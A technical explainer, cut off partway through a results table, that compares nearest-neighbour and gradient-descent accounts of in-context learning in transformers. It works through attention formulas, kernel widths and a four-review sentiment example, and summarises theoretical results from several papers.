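# Nearest-neighbour and gradient-descent accounts of in-context learning in transformers, and what kNN baselines show

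## In-context learning and the two kinds of classifier it is compared with

In-context learning (ICL) means producing answers that depend on examples in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally hold what a neural network has learned. ICL became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in GPT-3's prompt and let the model continue the text, which is called few-shot prompting. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

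Researchers have proposed two main explanations of in-context learning, each comparing it to an older method. In the first, the transformer matches the new case to similar examples and copies their labels, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. In the second, its layers fit a small internal model to the examples by something like gradient descent, then apply that model to the new case.

### A prompt with four demonstrations

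Here is a small prompt for classifying film reviews:

```
Review: Superb acting and a moving story.         Sentiment: positive
Review: Two tedious hours I will never get back.  Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm, funny film with a great cast.     Sentiment: positive
Review: A dull script, and the jokes fall flat.   Sentiment: negative
Review: A great cast, wasted on a dull script.    Sentiment:
```

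The first four lines are demonstrations, each an input with its label. The last line holds the query, the unlabelled input the model must classify. A capable language model continues with "negative".

A conventional classifier would learn from these reviews by changing its weights. The language model's weights are already fixed when it receives the prompt, and the same model will translate French if the demonstrations pair French words with English ones. Anything it learns from the demonstrations must therefore be in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the prompt.

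These demonstrations can also seem to teach more than they do. Both positive reviews praise the performers and neither negative review mentions them, so the rule "mentions the performers" fits all four labels as well as sentiment does, but it would label the query positive. A model that answers "negative" has drawn on prior knowledge, meaning what it already knows about the task from training. Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learned tasks "from scratch" or recognised tasks it had met in training, and they suspected that the answer varied by task. Unscrambling words seemed to be newly learned, while the ability to translate had to come from training. According to *Learning without training* (2025), Reynolds and McDonell went further in 2021 and questioned whether any true learning happens at prompt time.

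### What a transformer computes

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses 12,288 numbers per token. Each layer combines attention, which moves information between positions, with a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

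Attention is the only place where the query can meet the demonstrations. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (Every token has a query vector, so the term has nothing to do with the unlabelled review at the end of the prompt.) To update one position, the layer compares that position's query vector $q$ with the key vectors $k_i$ of the positions it may look at, and takes a weighted average of their value vectors $v_i$:

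$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

The dot product $q\cdot k_i$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The exponential and the division, together called the softmax, turn these scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The number $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Dot products tend to grow with that length, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to train on. For all positions at once they wrote the same operation as

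$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value vectors. A layer runs several such operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and calls them heads.

In a language model that generates text from left to right, a mask stops each position from looking at later ones. The query comes last, so it can draw on every demonstration, while the first demonstration is processed without access to the others. If the key vectors described the reviews and the value vectors carried their labels, the weighted average would already be a vote weighted by similarity, which is why attention reminds many people of nearest neighbours.

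### Keeping the examples or fitting weights to them

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier (kNN) gives a query the majority label of its $k$ most similar examples. When $k=1$, the method is called 1-NN and copies the label of the nearest example. To run kNN on the reviews, we have to choose a representation and a measure of distance. Suppose we represent each review by two counts, its words of praise and its words of complaint. The query has one word of praise ("great") and two of complaint ("wasted", "dull"), so it is at the point (1, 2).

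| Demonstration | Praise | Complaint | Label | Distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb acting… | 2 | 0 | positive | 2.24 |
| Two tedious hours… | 0 | 1 | negative | 1.41 |
| A warm, funny film… | 3 | 0 | positive | 2.83 |
| A dull script… | 0 | 2 | negative | 1.00 |

1-NN copies the label "negative" from the dull script. With $k=3$ the vote is two to one for "negative", and with $k=4$ it is a tie. Distance-weighted kNN breaks the tie by giving nearer examples more weight. If each vote is weighted by one over the distance, "negative" wins by 1.71 to 0.80. The choice of $k$ matters in larger datasets too. A larger $k$ suppresses noise but blurs the boundary between classes, according to scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* guide. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) traces the plain vote to Fix and Hodges in 1951 and the weighted one to Dudani in 1976.

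A linear classifier works from a formula. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks a class according to the sign of the total. Logistic regression is the usual version, and it also turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{positive}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $x$ holds the features, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. Fitting the classifier means finding values of $w$ and $b$ that give the demonstrations' true labels high probability. The standard measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss $L$, the average of $-\log p(\text{true label})$ over the examples. Gradient descent (GD) lowers it by repeated small changes: compute the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the parameters a little the other way,

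$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L ,$$

with the same rule for $b$. The step size $\eta$ sets how far each move goes.

With all weights at zero, the classifier gives each of the four reviews a probability of one half. A single step with $\eta=1$ moves the weight on praise to 0.625 and the weight on complaint to −0.375, and leaves $b$ at zero. The query's total is then $0.625\times 1-0.375\times 2=-0.125$, so its probability of being positive is about 47%, and the classifier narrowly labels it negative. This is one-step GD, which is prominent in the theory of ICL because a transformer layer can imitate it. Further steps move the probabilities much closer to 0 or 1. According to slides from Wellesley College, the loss of logistic regression is convex, so GD can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the lowest point. But as can happen with tiny datasets, a straight line separates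 the two classes here perfectly, so the loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow and never reaches a lowest point. In practice, one stops when the improvement becomes negligible or adds a penalty on large weights. The result is a converged linear classifier, whose predictions can differ from those of one-step GD.

kNN stores the examples and compares each new query with them. The scikit-learn documentation calls it "non-generalizing" because it never builds a general internal model. Logistic regression does most of its computation before any query arrives, when it fits three numbers ($w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$) to the four reviews. It then needs only those numbers to classify a new review, so deleting the original four would not change any prediction.

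A language model's behaviour is consistent with either kind of classifier. The demonstrations stay in the prompt, so the model could consult them just before it predicts, as kNN would, or it could have condensed them into a few activations several layers earlier. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) propose the second idea as a hypothesis, in which the network encodes a smaller model in its activations and trains that model while it processes the prompt.

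### What "implicitly does gradient descent" can mean

The GD account took shape in 2022. That August, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, 2022) trained small transformers from scratch on prompts made of numerical input-output pairs. They found that the transformers could predict unseen linear functions about as well as least squares, the optimal method for that problem. In November, Akyürek and colleagues studied which algorithm such networks use. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), von Oswald and colleagues showed at about the same time that one attention layer can be built by hand to perform a step of GD. Dai, Sun and colleagues (*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, 2022) extended the idea to pretrained language models and described ICL as "implicit finetuning". Direct comparisons between language models and kNN on the same demonstrations, such as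 Narnoli and Surdeanu's, are more recent.

A statement like "transformers implicitly do gradient descent" can carry any of three claims, and the literature does not always keep them apart:

- **Can express.** Some setting of a transformer's weights would make it run the algorithm.
- **Matches in output.** A particular trained model gives the same answers as the algorithm on some set of prompts.
- **Computes internally.** The trained model reaches its answers by carrying out the algorithm's steps.

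Akyürek and colleagues offered evidence of all three kinds, beginning with proofs. For inputs with $d$ features, they showed that a transformer with a constant number of layers and vectors whose size is proportional to $d$ can carry out one GD step. They then proved that a somewhat wider transformer can update the exact solution of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) one example at a time. The same architecture can therefore express at least two different algorithms, and we can't tell from the proofs alone which of them, if either, a trained network uses. Akyürek and colleagues described their results as bounds on the size needed to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

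For the outputs they needed a measure of agreement. Given two methods $A_1$ and $A_2$, they drew many random sets of demonstrations $D$ and new inputs $x'$, and averaged the squared difference between the predictions:

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A_1,A_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[(A_1(D)(x')-A_2(D)(x'))^2\big].$$

A value of zero means that the two methods give the same answers on such data, though they may compute them differently. In ridge regression, for example, one can solve for the best weights in a single calculation, update a running solution after each example, or take GD steps until the weights converge, and all three methods give the same predictions. The film reviews are a cruder example of the problem, since 1-NN, 3-NN, distance-weighted kNN and one-step GD all label the query "negative". If a model also labels it "negative", we can't tell from that label which of them the model resembles.

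Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of 1,000 cases can disagree on 200 of them if they make their errors on different cases. Narnoli and Surdeanu make this point about their own accuracy figures, then compare the labels case by case.

Disagreement between a model and a baseline is more informative than agreement, because a model whose answers differ systematically from those of 1-NN with a given distance measure is not running that version of 1-NN. Garg and colleagues reasoned partly in this way. Nearest neighbours made far larger errors than their transformer, so they concluded that the transformer had to contain something more complex. That inference seems sound to me, but it excludes only the nearest-neighbour variant they tested.

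 *Process-Constituted Intelligence* would call a match on outputs alone weak equivalence.

 

The paper, published in 2026, contrasts this with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's stricter standard, under which two systems must also share an algorithm. It ties the distinction to David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what function a system computes from how it computes it.

A good match on familiar prompts may not even show that the model has a general method. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) warns that a shortcut that works only on the tested distribution could score as well on in-context regression as a generalisable procedure would. It cites arithmetic as a parallel, since language models appear to solve arithmetic problems with a collection of memorised heuristics rather than a single algorithm.

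Showing that a transformer runs a particular algorithm internally requires evidence from inside the network. Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small auxiliary networks trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations, and recovered the weight vector that least squares would have found. The transformer stored this vector in a nonlinear form, unlike their hand-built constructions, and they called the evidence preliminary. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. A more demanding test is to alter the stored quantity and check whether the model's answer changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

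## Attention as a similarity-weighted vote over the demonstrations

With suitable weights, a single softmax attention layer labels a query by a vote in which more similar demonstrations count for more. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published the formula for this vote in 1964, as a way to estimate an unknown function from scattered measurements. The vote becomes exactly 1-NN as the softmax temperature approaches zero, but it does not exactly match kNN for larger $k$.

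### What enters the layer and what leaves it

Theorists usually simplify the prompt before they analyse it. Each demonstration becomes a single vector that holds an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The query becomes a vector that holds its input $x$ and a zero in the label's place. In the simplest setting of the layer's matrices, a demonstration's key vector is its input, its value vector is its label, and the query vector is $x$. The layer's output is then an average of the $N$ demonstrations' labels, weighted by the softmax of the dot products $x\cdot x_i$:

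$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(x\cdot x_i/\tau)\,y_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x\cdot x_j/\tau)} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ replaces the $\sqrt{d_k}$ of standard attention. The result lies between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the predicted label. For instance, a result of −0.6 means that the negative demonstrations have 80% of the weight.

This is a special case of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator,

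$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)} ,$$

where the kernel $K$ is any function that gives larger values to more similar inputs. With numerical labels, the same formula predicts a number by taking a weighted average.

In a real prompt, a review and its label occupy different tokens, so one layer can't read both from the same vector. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives a construction for this case. The first layer finds the nearest input and picks up the position of its label, and the next layer fetches the label from there.

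### From dot products to distances

kNN usually ranks demonstrations by distance, while attention ranks them by dot product. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, work out when the resulting weights agree. They start from the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2)$, in which $h$ is the kernel width. Since $\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert x_i\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot x_i$, the kernel splits into three factors:

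$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2}\right).$$

The first factor is the same for every demonstration, so it cancels when the estimator divides by the total. The second also cancels if all the demonstration vectors have the same length. The remaining factor gives softmax attention with $\tau=h^2$.

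When the lengths differ, long vectors get more weight than their distance from the query justifies, and the effect can be large. With the film reviews' counts of praise and complaint as vectors, the dot products with the query (1, 2) are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second-highest score goes to "A warm, funny film", the review farthest from the query. With $\tau=1$ it gets 22% of the weight, compared with 2% under a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

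Extra layers can remove this distortion. In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) constructed a transformer whose early layers compute the squared distance from the query to each demonstration. Its last layer applies the softmax to those distances, which reproduces the Gaussian estimator exactly. They also trained transformers on regression tasks, and the last layer's attention scores correlated strongly with a Gaussian kernel.

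### Narrowing the kernel

The kernel width determines how many demonstrations have a real say. Here are the Gaussian weights of the four reviews at several widths:

| Kernel width | Superb acting… (positive) | Two tedious hours… (negative) | A warm, funny film… (positive) | A dull script… (negative) | Total for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
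| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A very wide kernel gives every review almost the same weight, so the vote approaches the two-to-two tie of 4-NN. As the kernel narrows, nearly all the weight goes to the dull-script review, and the vote approaches 1-NN. A demonstration at distance $r_2$ gets $\exp(-(r_2^2-r_1^2)/2h^2)$ times the weight of the nearest one, which is at distance $r_1$. This ratio goes to zero as $h$ shrinks, even if $r_2$ is only slightly larger than $r_1$.

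Standard attention starts far from that limit. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that, for key and query vectors of length one, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ amounts to a kernel width of $d_k^{1/4}$. When the vectors have 64 entries, the width is about 2.8. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so even the most dissimilar demonstration possible would get 78% of the weight of an exact match. To behave like 1-NN, the layer needs larger scores, which it can get from longer key and query vectors. Doubling the length of both multiplies the scores by four and halves the effective width.

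The same softmax attention formula can also be read as one step of gradient descent on a kernel model, a derivation given in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025).

### Training a layer to be 1-NN

A layer that can express 1-NN won't necessarily learn it. In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent can train a single softmax layer to perform 1-NN when the training target is the label of the nearest demonstration.

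The proof assumes that the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from the surface of a sphere, so they all have the same length. It also assumes that the labels are uncorrelated with one another, as when a coin flip decides each one. The number of demonstrations must be at least of order $\sqrt d\log d$, where $d$ is the number of input features. The value matrix stays fixed during training, and the attention weights start at zero except for one entry. That entry reduces the query's attention to itself, which would dilute the vote because the query's label slot holds a zero.

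The symmetry of this setting leaves only two numbers to train. One, $\xi_1$, multiplies the dot products between the query and the demonstrations, so it acts as $1/h^2$. The other suppresses the query's attention to itself. Li and colleagues showed that both grow without limit, and that the second exceeds the first by enough to keep the query out of the vote. The kernel width $h$ therefore shrinks towards zero. The training loss vanishes even though it is not convex and gradient descent could have stalled elsewhere.

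Another theorem covers test prompts from other distributions, provided that the inputs stay on the sphere and the labels stay bounded. The trained layer remains close to 1-NN if the nearest demonstration is clearly nearer than any demonstration with a different label. Near a boundary between labels, a kernel of small but nonzero width can still mix labels from both sides. In experiments with 16 to 64 demonstrations, the layer also converged to 1-NN when trained from random weights with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of prompts.

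The result's relevance to language models depends on the training target. Li and colleagues trained the model directly to predict the nearest example's label, and the labels were random, so there was no simpler rule to learn. The theorem shows that ordinary training can reach 1-NN, but it gives no reason to expect the same from training on text or on tasks with smooth rules.

### A kernel width fitted to the training tasks

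For tasks with smooth rules and noisy labels, a very narrow kernel is a poor choice because it copies any error in the nearest label. A wide kernel averages out these errors but includes labels from places where the true function has a different value. The best width balances these two sources of error.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) proved in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* that a softmax layer with the lowest possible training loss strikes this balance. They considered regression tasks whose functions share a maximum steepness $L$, known as the Lipschitz constant: between any two inputs, the function changes by at most $L$ times the distance. The labels carry random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. One of their two families consists of functions with one slope on each side of a fold. For that family, the best layer multiplies the dot products by a factor $w$ whose size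 satisfies, up to constants that depend on $d$,

$$\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}\;\le\;|w|\;\le\;\Lambda^{2/(d+2)},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{NL^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Like $\xi_1$, the factor $w$ acts as $1/h^2$, so the kernel narrows when the functions are steeper or the prompt has more demonstrations, and widens when the labels are noisier. The dependence is weak. With five features, making the functions ten times as steep multiplies $\Lambda$ by 100 but raises the lower bound only by a factor of 1.9 and the upper bound by 3.7. The bounds for the other family, linear functions with a constant term, are similar but have slightly different exponents.

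The theorem assumes inputs from a sphere, or from a linearly stretched version of one, and noise that is neither negligible nor overwhelming. It also describes the minimum of the training loss without proving that gradient descent finds it. In experiments, though, the trained weights followed the predicted trends. The scores grew with steepness and with the number of demonstrations, and grew more slowly under heavier noise.

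The two sets of results are consistent because how closely a trained layer resembles 1-NN depends on the tasks it was trained on. With coin-flip labels and a 1-NN target, the label can change abruptly from one point to the next, and Collins and colleagues note that the best layer for such a target attends only to the nearest demonstration. At the other extreme, if every training function is constant, the best layer averages all the labels equally.

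The width then stays fixed for new tasks. Collins and colleagues tested layers on cosine functions of steepness 1. A layer trained on linear functions of the same steepness did well. Layers trained on cosines of steepness 0.1 or 10 did much worse, even though the test functions were also cosines. With kNN, by contrast, one usually chooses $k$ afresh for each dataset.

Linear attention has no such width to adjust. Its weights are proportional to the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the relative weights unchanged. For the folded functions, Collins and colleagues proved that linear attention's error stays at least of order $L^2$, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contains.

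### Why a kernel vote is not kNN

Unlike kNN, softmax attention gives every demonstration some weight, and nearer ones get more. Santos and colleagues show that it becomes true kNN only if one keeps just the $k$ highest-scoring demonstrations and weights them equally.

A kernel-weighted vote and a $k$-nearest-neighbour vote can give different answers. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a demonstration at distance 1 has a kernel value of 0.607 and one at distance 2 has 0.135. If there is one positive demonstration at distance 1 and the negative ones are all at distance 2, the kernel vote is positive with four negatives and negative with five. 1-NN predicts "positive" in both cases and 3-NN predicts "negative" in both, so neither always matches the kernel vote.

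Perhaps some cleverer choice of weights would make one layer compute 3-NN anyway. Wu and Cao (2026) rule this out in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*. The smallest case, with $k=3$ and five demonstrations A to E, contains the main idea. The sign of the output depends only on the upper sum in the attention formula, because the lower sum is always positive. In the upper sum, each demonstration's contribution depends on its own distance and label, and the positions of the others have no effect on it. (The full proof also handles terms that don't depend on the labels.)

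Suppose first that A is nearest, followed by B and C, with D and E far away. If A is positive while B and C are negative, 3-NN predicts "negative", so B and C together must outweigh A.

If D and E now move closer to the query than A, while A, B and C stay where they are, the three nearest are D, E and A. When D and E have opposite labels, A's label decides the vote, even if B and C both have the other label. This has to hold whether A is positive or negative, and a difference between D's and E's contributions could help A's label in only one of those cases. A must therefore outweigh B and C together, which contradicts the first case, since the contributions of A, B and C haven't changed.

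The general result covers every odd $k$ from 3 to $N-2$. It assumes binary labels, unit-length input vectors with at least two features, and a layer with one attention head and fixed, finite weights. For any such layer, there is a prompt on which it disagrees with kNN, even when the demonstrations' distances to the query are required to be clearly separated. The theorem guarantees only one such prompt, so it doesn't show how often the layer fails. In experiments, layers that Wu and Cao trained to give the 3-NN or 5-NN answer directly were substantially less accurate than the alternative described next.

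### Counting neighbours one at a time

The same architecture can compute kNN if it first generates $k-1$ intermediate tokens, a procedure called chain of thought. In Wu and Cao's construction, each demonstration carries a tag that identifies its position. The query's token holds a running total of labels, initially zero, and a record of the tags it has collected. Each pass through the layer does three things:

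1. It gives nearly all the attention to the most similar demonstration whose tag is not yet in the record.
2. It adds that demonstration's label to the running total and its tag to the record.
3. It appends the result as a new token, from which the next pass starts.

In the attention score, a large positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the similarity, which makes the kernel very narrow, and a large negative number $\beta$ penalises any tag already in the record. The construction works in the limit where $\beta/\alpha$ approaches −2. Similarities between unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, so subtracting 2 places a used demonstration below every unused one.

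For example, suppose three demonstrations have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and labels of +1, −1 and −1. The first pass selects the demonstration at 0.9 and sets the total to +1. That demonstration's score (divided by $\alpha$) then drops to −1.1, so the second pass selects the one at 0.6 and the total returns to zero. The third pass selects the one at 0.2 and brings the total to −1, whose sign gives the 3-NN answer, "negative". The value of $k$ is not stored in the weights and depends only on how many tokens the model generates before it answers.

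Wu and Cao also proved that gradient descent starting from zero finds these weights. Their assumptions resemble those of Li and colleagues: uniform inputs on a sphere, uncorrelated labels with suitable symmetries, a fixed value matrix, enough demonstrations and a small step size. The training loss covers only the first selection, but its target includes the tag as well as the label and so specifies the record that later passes will need. When Wu and Cao trained a layer on prompts with 20 demonstrations and 10 features, its accuracy on well-separated test prompts approached 100% for $k=1$, 3 and 5.

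A language model that gives the label as its next token can't use this route, because it generates no intermediate tokens. Its many layers might serve the same purpose, each selecting another neighbour, but neither theorem covers a deep network. If such a model matches 3-NN on some prompts, it could instead be computing a kernel vote of suitable width. The two methods would disagree on prompts like the one with five negative demonstrations.

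### What "similar" means inside a model

So far, similarity has meant closeness between the inputs themselves, but a transformer can change how the inputs are represented before comparing them. Even a single layer does this through its key and query matrices, which can stretch some directions and erase others. For linear functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, Collins and colleagues proved that the weight matrix with the lowest training loss ignores every irrelevant direction. Two inputs that differ only in those directions then count as identical. The result holds within a bounded set of symmetric weight matrices, with either noise-free labels or just two demonstrations.

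In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) modified TabICL, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table using labelled rows as demonstrations. They replaced its final prediction stage with an explicit vote over the demonstrations and fine-tuned the rest. Across 55 datasets, mean accuracy was 82.87% with a Gaussian vote and 82.79% with a kNN vote, compared with 82.91% for a similar model that kept an ordinary neural network at the end.

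Their kNN vote was about five percentage points more accurate than kNN on the raw inputs when both relied on a similar number of rows. On a diabetes dataset with $k=5$, it scored 75.3% against 68.8%. The neighbours it chose were much closer to the query in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, and farther in skin thickness, than those chosen by kNN on the raw inputs.

A learned representation also complicates the nearest-neighbour account. TabICL combines the demonstrations' labels with their inputs before the layers that produce the final representation, so the query's position in that representation can depend on the labels. This is impossible in ordinary kNN with a fixed distance. A model might use its earlier layers to identify which features separate the classes and only then take a vote among neighbours, in which case much of the learning would happen before the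 vote. The same could be true of the pretrained language models in Han and colleagues' kernel-regression account, which Miftachov and colleagues cite as evidence for the kernel view.

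## How attention layers can carry out gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) presents a hand-built attention layer without softmax that exactly matches one step of gradient descent, using a single head and no feed-forward network. Each additional layer of the same kind performs another step.

### One step from one layer

Suppose a linear model predicts a label as $w\cdot x$. Its squared loss on $N$ demonstrations, and the gradient of that loss, are

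$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla_w L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

At $w=0$ the model predicts zero for everything, so the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. A step of size $\eta$ against it gives the weights $w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. For a query with input $x_q$, the model then predicts

$$\hat y=w_1\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

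The last expression no longer contains any weights. It multiplies each demonstration's label by the dot product of that demonstration's input with the query, then adds up the results. Linear attention does the same computation when the keys are the inputs and the values are the labels.

In the film-review example, the dot products with the query are 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the labels are +1, −1, +1 and −1. With $\eta=0.2$, the prediction is $\frac{0.2}{4}(2-2+3-4)=-0.05$, a weak "negative". Computing the weights first gives $w_1=(0.25,-0.15)$ and the same prediction, $0.25\times1-0.15\times2=-0.05$. The logistic-regression step in the first section moved the weights in the same direction, because at zero weights the two losses have proportional gradients.

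To build this into a transformer layer, von Oswald and colleagues use the combined tokens of the previous section, $(x_i,y_i)$ for a demonstration and $(x_q,0)$ for the query. For a model that starts from zero weights, their matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I .$$

The key and query matrices zero out the label, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix zeroes out the input and reverses the sign of the label. The layer sums the values weighted by their scores, scales the sum with the projection matrix $P$, and adds the result to the token. At the query, this changes the label slot from 0 to $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i(x_i\cdot x_q)$, and the output stage multiplies by −1 to recover the prediction. The step size $\eta$ is part of the layer's weights,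 so training sets it once for all prompts.

### Further layers, further steps

The reversed sign allows layers to be stacked to carry out further GD steps. The first layer updates the demonstrations as well as the query, changing each demonstration's label slot from $y_j$ to $y_j-w_1\cdot x_j$, the error that remains after the first step. A second layer with the same matrices then uses these errors in place of the labels. This matches the second GD step, because the gradient depends on the labels only through the current errors.

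| Film reviews, $\eta=0.2$ | Superb acting… | Two tedious hours… | A warm, funny film… | A dull script… | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| After one layer | 0.50 | −0.85 | 0.25 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| After two layers | 0.33 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.48 | −0.19 |
| Limit of many layers | 0.23 | −0.40 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.82 |

The last row is the least-squares solution. The network changes the data, so it never represents $w$ explicitly.

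Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training produces these weights. They trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression tasks. Each task had a new weight vector and ten demonstrations with ten features each. The layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one-step GD with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices also matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the test inputs had a larger range than the training inputs, the layer and one-step GD failed to the same degree. These results are evidence about the layer's internal computation as well as its outputs, although a layer this small has few other ways to use the demonstrations.

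Deeper trained networks did better than the same number of plain GD steps. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant, GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs by $x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so GD can progress more evenly across directions. With a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each of five layers, GD++ made almost the same predictions as the trained network. But averaging the two models' weights now raised the loss, so the evidence for an internal match is weaker than for one layer.

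### From one-step GD to least squares

Akyürek and colleagues' construction does store a weight vector in the activations. They showed that one transformer layer can perform any of four operations: copying numbers between tokens, multiplying matrices held in a token, dividing, and applying a linear map and adding a constant. A chain of these operations computes $w\cdot x_i$, subtracts $y_i$, multiplies the error by $x_i$, adjusts $w$ and copies it to the query. The chain needs many more layers than von Oswald and colleagues' design.

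Akyürek and colleagues tested trained networks with ordinary softmax attention and separate tokens for inputs and labels. The main model had 16 layers and was given prompts of up to 40 input-label pairs, with eight features per input. On noise-free data, its predictions were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of pairs. One-step GD matched the model's predictions much less closely, as did two versions of 3-NN, one averaging the three labels equally and one weighting them by distance.

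With fewer than eight demonstrations, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. In this case, the transformer's predictions agreed with those of the shortest vector, which least squares selects by convention. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the same vector, so this agreement can't distinguish a direct solution from many steps of gradient descent.

The predictor that best matched the transformer changed in two experiments. In one, Akyürek and colleagues added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels and drew the true weights with variance $\tau^2$. The optimal method for such data is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. As the noise increased, so did the penalty that best matched the transformer, and it was always the optimal one.

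In the other experiment, they varied the depth. One-layer models were closest to one-step GD, though the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. A single iterative method that gets further in deeper networks could produce a similar progression, without the models using three different algorithms, because GD that stops early also produces smaller weights than least squares, much as a ridge penalty does.

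On a problem with four features, the probes described in the first section could read the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ starting around layer 7 and the least-squares weights starting around layer 12. Up to a constant, that sum is the weight vector after one step of GD. The formula for ridge regression starts from the same sum, so both accounts predict that it appears first, and the timing doesn't distinguish them.

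### When one step is the best a layer can do

Two theoretical papers explain why a trained linear layer would carry out GD. They show that, for certain data, no other setting of the layer has a lower average loss. The papers are *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023).

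All inputs in the table are Gaussian, with covariance $I$ (independent features of equal variance) or a general covariance $\Sigma$. Ahn and colleagues assume noise-free labels, while Mahankali and colleagues study noisy ones. "Restricted" means most entries of the weight matrices are fixed at zero.

| Result | Layers | Inputs | True function | Setting identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | 1 | $\Sigma$ | Linear, weights with covariance $I$ | One preconditioned step, global minimum |
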